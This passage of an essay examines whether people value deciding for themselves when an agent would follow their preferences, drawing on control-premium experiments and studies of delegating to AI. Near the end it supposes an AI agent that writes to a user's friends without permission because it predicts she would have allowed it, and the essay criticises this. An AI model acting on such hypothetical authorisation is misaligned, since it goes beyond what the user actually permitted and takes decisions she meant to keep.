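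Neri and Rommeswinkel say a person experiences interference when somebody else's preferences determine what she gets, and freedom when her own do. By these definitions, a perfect agent with no aims of its own gives Nora freedom and does not interfere. So if people want to decide only because they dislike interference, they should be content with such an agent. But if they want to carry out their own decisions, many might still miss deciding.

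The French and Japanese results do not settle this. Participants picked a project and an effort level before they knew whose choices would count, and the program ignored both. They may have wanted to decide for themselves, or they may only have wanted their plan carried out, which a program that copied their choices would have done. According to Neri and Rommeswinkel, Bartling and colleagues found that people valued a decision more when the agent's interests were closer to their own. This is some evidence that people would still care about control if the decider wanted the same things they did, though sharing someone's interests is different from following their preference.

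*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants could win $20 by betting either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. Participants first estimated both probabilities, so the researchers could separate a taste for control from overconfidence. Given these estimates, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets. Participants differed a lot, however. A 2012 version of the paper reports that the most common premium was zero and that some people preferred to bet on their partner.

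In all these experiments, the other decider could produce a different result. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2020), in *Don't patronize me!*, removed that possibility. Participants solved a logic puzzle, and another participant could then step in with the correct solution. About a fifth of those who had solved it correctly paid to keep their own solution instead of accepting an identical one. They were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about 26% of the bonus for solving the puzzle.

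Some of those who refused did so to send a message. About 25% refused when the other person would learn of the refusal, whether or not that person also learned that their solution had been right, compared with about 14% when the other person would not find out. That 14% was still more than the share who made an equally expensive mistake, so perhaps one person in seven cared about being the author even when nobody would know.

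This experiment is the closest to the case of the perfect agent, but the two solutions were identical because the puzzle had one right answer, not because the person who stepped in was following anyone's preference. The participants had also already solved the puzzle, and people may be more attached to a solution they have found than to a choice they have not yet made.

People may also pay for control because they wrongly think it brings them luck. Lübbecke and Schnedler describe an experiment by Sloof and von Siemens in which participants paid to choose between two identical lotteries. Sloof and von Siemens argue that these participants believed choosing would improve their chances. If so, their apparent preference for deciding comes partly from a mistaken belief about results.

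### When the decider is an AI

Recent studies with AI come closer to the question in one way, because some of the deciders are meant to follow the participant's preferences. Ellis and Huang's two AIs predicted participants' preferences, and the AIs' choices could determine how much participants were paid. Participants had to pick one of the two to act for them, and they picked the better predictor about half the time, as they would by chance. But they never chose between an AI and deciding for themselves, so the experiment does not show how much they valued deciding.

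Researchers have also studied how much of a task people would hand over. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiating with several others could use an AI as an advisor that made suggestions or as a delegate that acted for them. Those who preferred the advisor mostly said they wanted to stay in control, and they accepted more mental work to do so. Those who preferred the delegate wanted to avoid that work. The study calls the preference for the advisor a control premium, but it did not measure people's need for autonomy directly, and some participants simply distrusted the AI. Someone who keeps the final say because the AI might make a mistake has a predictive reason for choosing, and a perfect agent would remove that reason.

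*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked the same users about tasks at work and in everyday life. They were often willing to let AI do much of a task if they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. This fits the idea that people care more about having the final say than about making each choice. However, what people say in a survey about imaginary agents may differ from what they do after a year with a real one.

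None of these experiments measures what people would pay to decide for themselves when the alternative is a decider that follows their preferences. Such a test is hard to design because, to prove to someone that the AI will choose as she would, researchers have to let her choose first, and then she has already decided. They could instead show her the AI's record. Suppose it has matched 98 of her last 100 choices, and a wrong choice costs her $10. Letting it make the next choice then costs her 20 cents on average. If she pays a dollar to choose for herself, most of that dollar probably reflects the value she places on choosing, unless she is very cautious or doesn't believe the record. Researchers could repeat the test with presents for her family and with brands of printer paper, to see whether she pays more to choose the presents herself.

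### People who are glad not to choose

Many people would pay nothing to make a choice themselves. About four in five of Lübbecke and Schnedler's successful participants accepted the other person's solution, and people often hand over decisions without feeling any loss. A woman who lets her husband plan every holiday may think that not having to plan is part of the holiday. Insisting that she choose the hotels herself for the sake of her freedom would deny her both the outcome and the process she prefers.

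She has also decided to let him choose. Delegating is a way to exercise control, and it can protect much of what Scanlon and Enoch care about. Nobody has judged her incompetent, and she still has the final say if she can take the job back. The arrangement may even express something about her, such as trust in her husband's taste. If Nora chooses in this way to let an agent handle her meetings, it would be strange to say that each meeting it declines makes her less free.

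A general permission covers some decisions better than others. In January Nora ticks a box that lets the agent answer her correspondence, and in June a friend's father dies. The agent writes him the same condolence letter she would have written. She did authorise this, in a sense, but she was thinking of emails about committee meetings, and her friend would want to know that she had sat down and thought about him. A good agent would take this into account and leave the letter to her.

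The person also has to have actually delegated the decision. An agent that had no permission to write to Nora's friends might correctly predict that she would have given it, and go ahead. It would then be relying on hypothetical authorisation, which is open to Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts. Nora's agent does not need to guess, because it can ask her once, and she can tell it which decisions she wants to keep.
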